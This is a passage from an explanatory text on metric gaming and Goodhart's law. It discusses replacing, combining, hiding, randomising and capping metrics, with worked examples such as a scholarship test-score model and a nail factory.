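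Replacing the metric makes sense if it never measured the right thing. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions. Students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning. Adjusting the count wouldn't fix this, because the marks would still reward asking instead of whatever made the curious students learn. But a new metric has unknown faults, and people have to learn how it works. If the people choosing it have incompatible goals, they may also settle on a compromise that serves none of them.

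### Why a repair can start new gains

In the effort model, the website owner turned to buying links after 25 hours because each hour of it added 1 point to the metric. If the search engine halves the value of links, repairs to the site become the better use of time again, and the owner goes back to them until hour 100. Those 75 hours of repairs add 50 points to quality. If someone then discovers a new trick worth 1 point an hour, the owner will switch to it immediately.

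Replacing the metric can even reverse the damage. Suppose the nail factory has pushed its number of nails to the limit, and its quality has dropped to 6. If the managers now judge it on the number of nails plus three-quarters of their size, the factory scores highest at the combination of number and size where quality is 8. The new metric still gives size too little weight, since size counts fully toward quality, but it is close enough to bring the factory back to the best point.

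Karwowski and colleagues propose using their stopping rule to time such repairs. The developer optimises until the rule's stopping condition is met, collects more information about quality, uses it to bring the metric closer to quality and lower the angle θ, and then continues. They prove that this process eventually reaches the best possible strategy, provided the repairs can make θ as small as necessary. The developer needs expensive judgements only when the existing metric is no longer safe to follow.

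### Combining, hiding and randomising metrics

A single metric gives no weight to anything it leaves out. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't count at all. Even a crude extra measure, such as the time spent on art, gives the school a reason not to cut the subject completely. Several metrics are also harder to game at once, as with the test and homework marks discussed earlier, though adding metrics achieves little if one trick raises them all. But a complicated score is harder to understand, so people may not know what to work on, and its designers may find gaming harder to spot.

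Hiding the metric prevents people from aiming at it directly. This works best when the metric is used only once, as with an exam whose questions are new each year. With repeated use, people can work out what counts from who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on the scores have a reason to leak it. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to know what to improve, as it did when Google kept its ranking signals secret.

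An organisation can instead publish a list of possible measures and choose among them, or set their weights, after the work is done. Manheim thinks this discourages gaming because the organisation can discard a measure that people have gamed. But it delays feedback and lets whoever chooses favour friends, so he recommends leaving the choice to someone not directly involved.

A lottery removes the favouritism. If a school draws one of five measures at the end of the year, a teacher who has gamed only one of them has a one-in-five chance of benefiting. On average that is the same reward as if the school had averaged all five, so the lottery discourages only teachers who dislike the risk from gaming. It does save the school from collecting all five measures. However, two teachers who did equally good work may get different rewards.

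People who understand the work can notice things that no formula includes, as when programmers recognise a colleague's fast but sloppy code. But peer ratings take up working time and encourage people to flatter their colleagues, or to undermine them if only a few can win.

### Lowering the stakes

Giving a metric less weight can make it more accurate. Suppose a university sets scholarships by a test score and wants each award to match the applicant's ability. Some families can get coaching much more easily than others, and they buy more of it when each point is worth more. If w is the award per point, then

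score = ability + w × access to coaching

with everything measured from the average. If ability and access are unrelated and vary equally, the average squared error of the awards is (1 − w)² + w⁴.

| Award per point (w) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A university that repeatedly adjusts the award to fit its latest data will settle at 0.68 per point. It would do better to commit to 0.59, because families would buy less coaching and the scores would reflect ability more closely. Keeping that commitment takes discipline, since the more accurate scores will then seem to justify an award of 0.74. The example also treats ability as fixed. If applicants study harder when more is at stake, lowering the stakes will reduce real learning somewhat.

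Another way to lower the stakes is to reward people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it. Manheim argues that a salesperson with a fixed sales target has less reason to pester customers than one who is paid for every sale. But some people will stop trying once they reach the standard, and a limit meant as a safeguard can become a target. He cites the view that airlines treat the maximum hours a crew may work as a target.

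Capping the reward doesn't help much if low scores can still hurt workers. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a company, Beta Corp., where a high score on an internal metric brought little except freedom from scrutiny, but a low score put promotions at risk. Workers still gamed the metric. Managers praised rising scores and sent low scorers for advice to colleagues who were gaming heavily. The company also judged scores relative to one another, so an honest worker could fall behind just because others started gaming.

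### When to abandon a metric

Evidence of gaming doesn't by itself show that people would be better off without the metric. In the scholarship example, the university's average squared error is 1.00 if it ignores the test and 0.32 if it uses the test and families game it. If a minister had scrapped England's four-hour emergency target at the first report of unnecessary admissions, deaths probably wouldn't have fallen as they did.

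Results with the metric should be compared with what would happen without it. At round 8, going back to the original system would lower the email company's quality by another 7 points, while going back to round 5 would raise it by 8.

Abandoning the metric is better when it draws effort away from something essential that nobody can measure, as with the contractor whose speed bonus left no time for care. It also makes sense when the remaining gains are worth less than the cost of measuring and policing them. Manheim adds that measurement can discourage people who already care about the work, and cites research in which civil servants did better with more autonomy.
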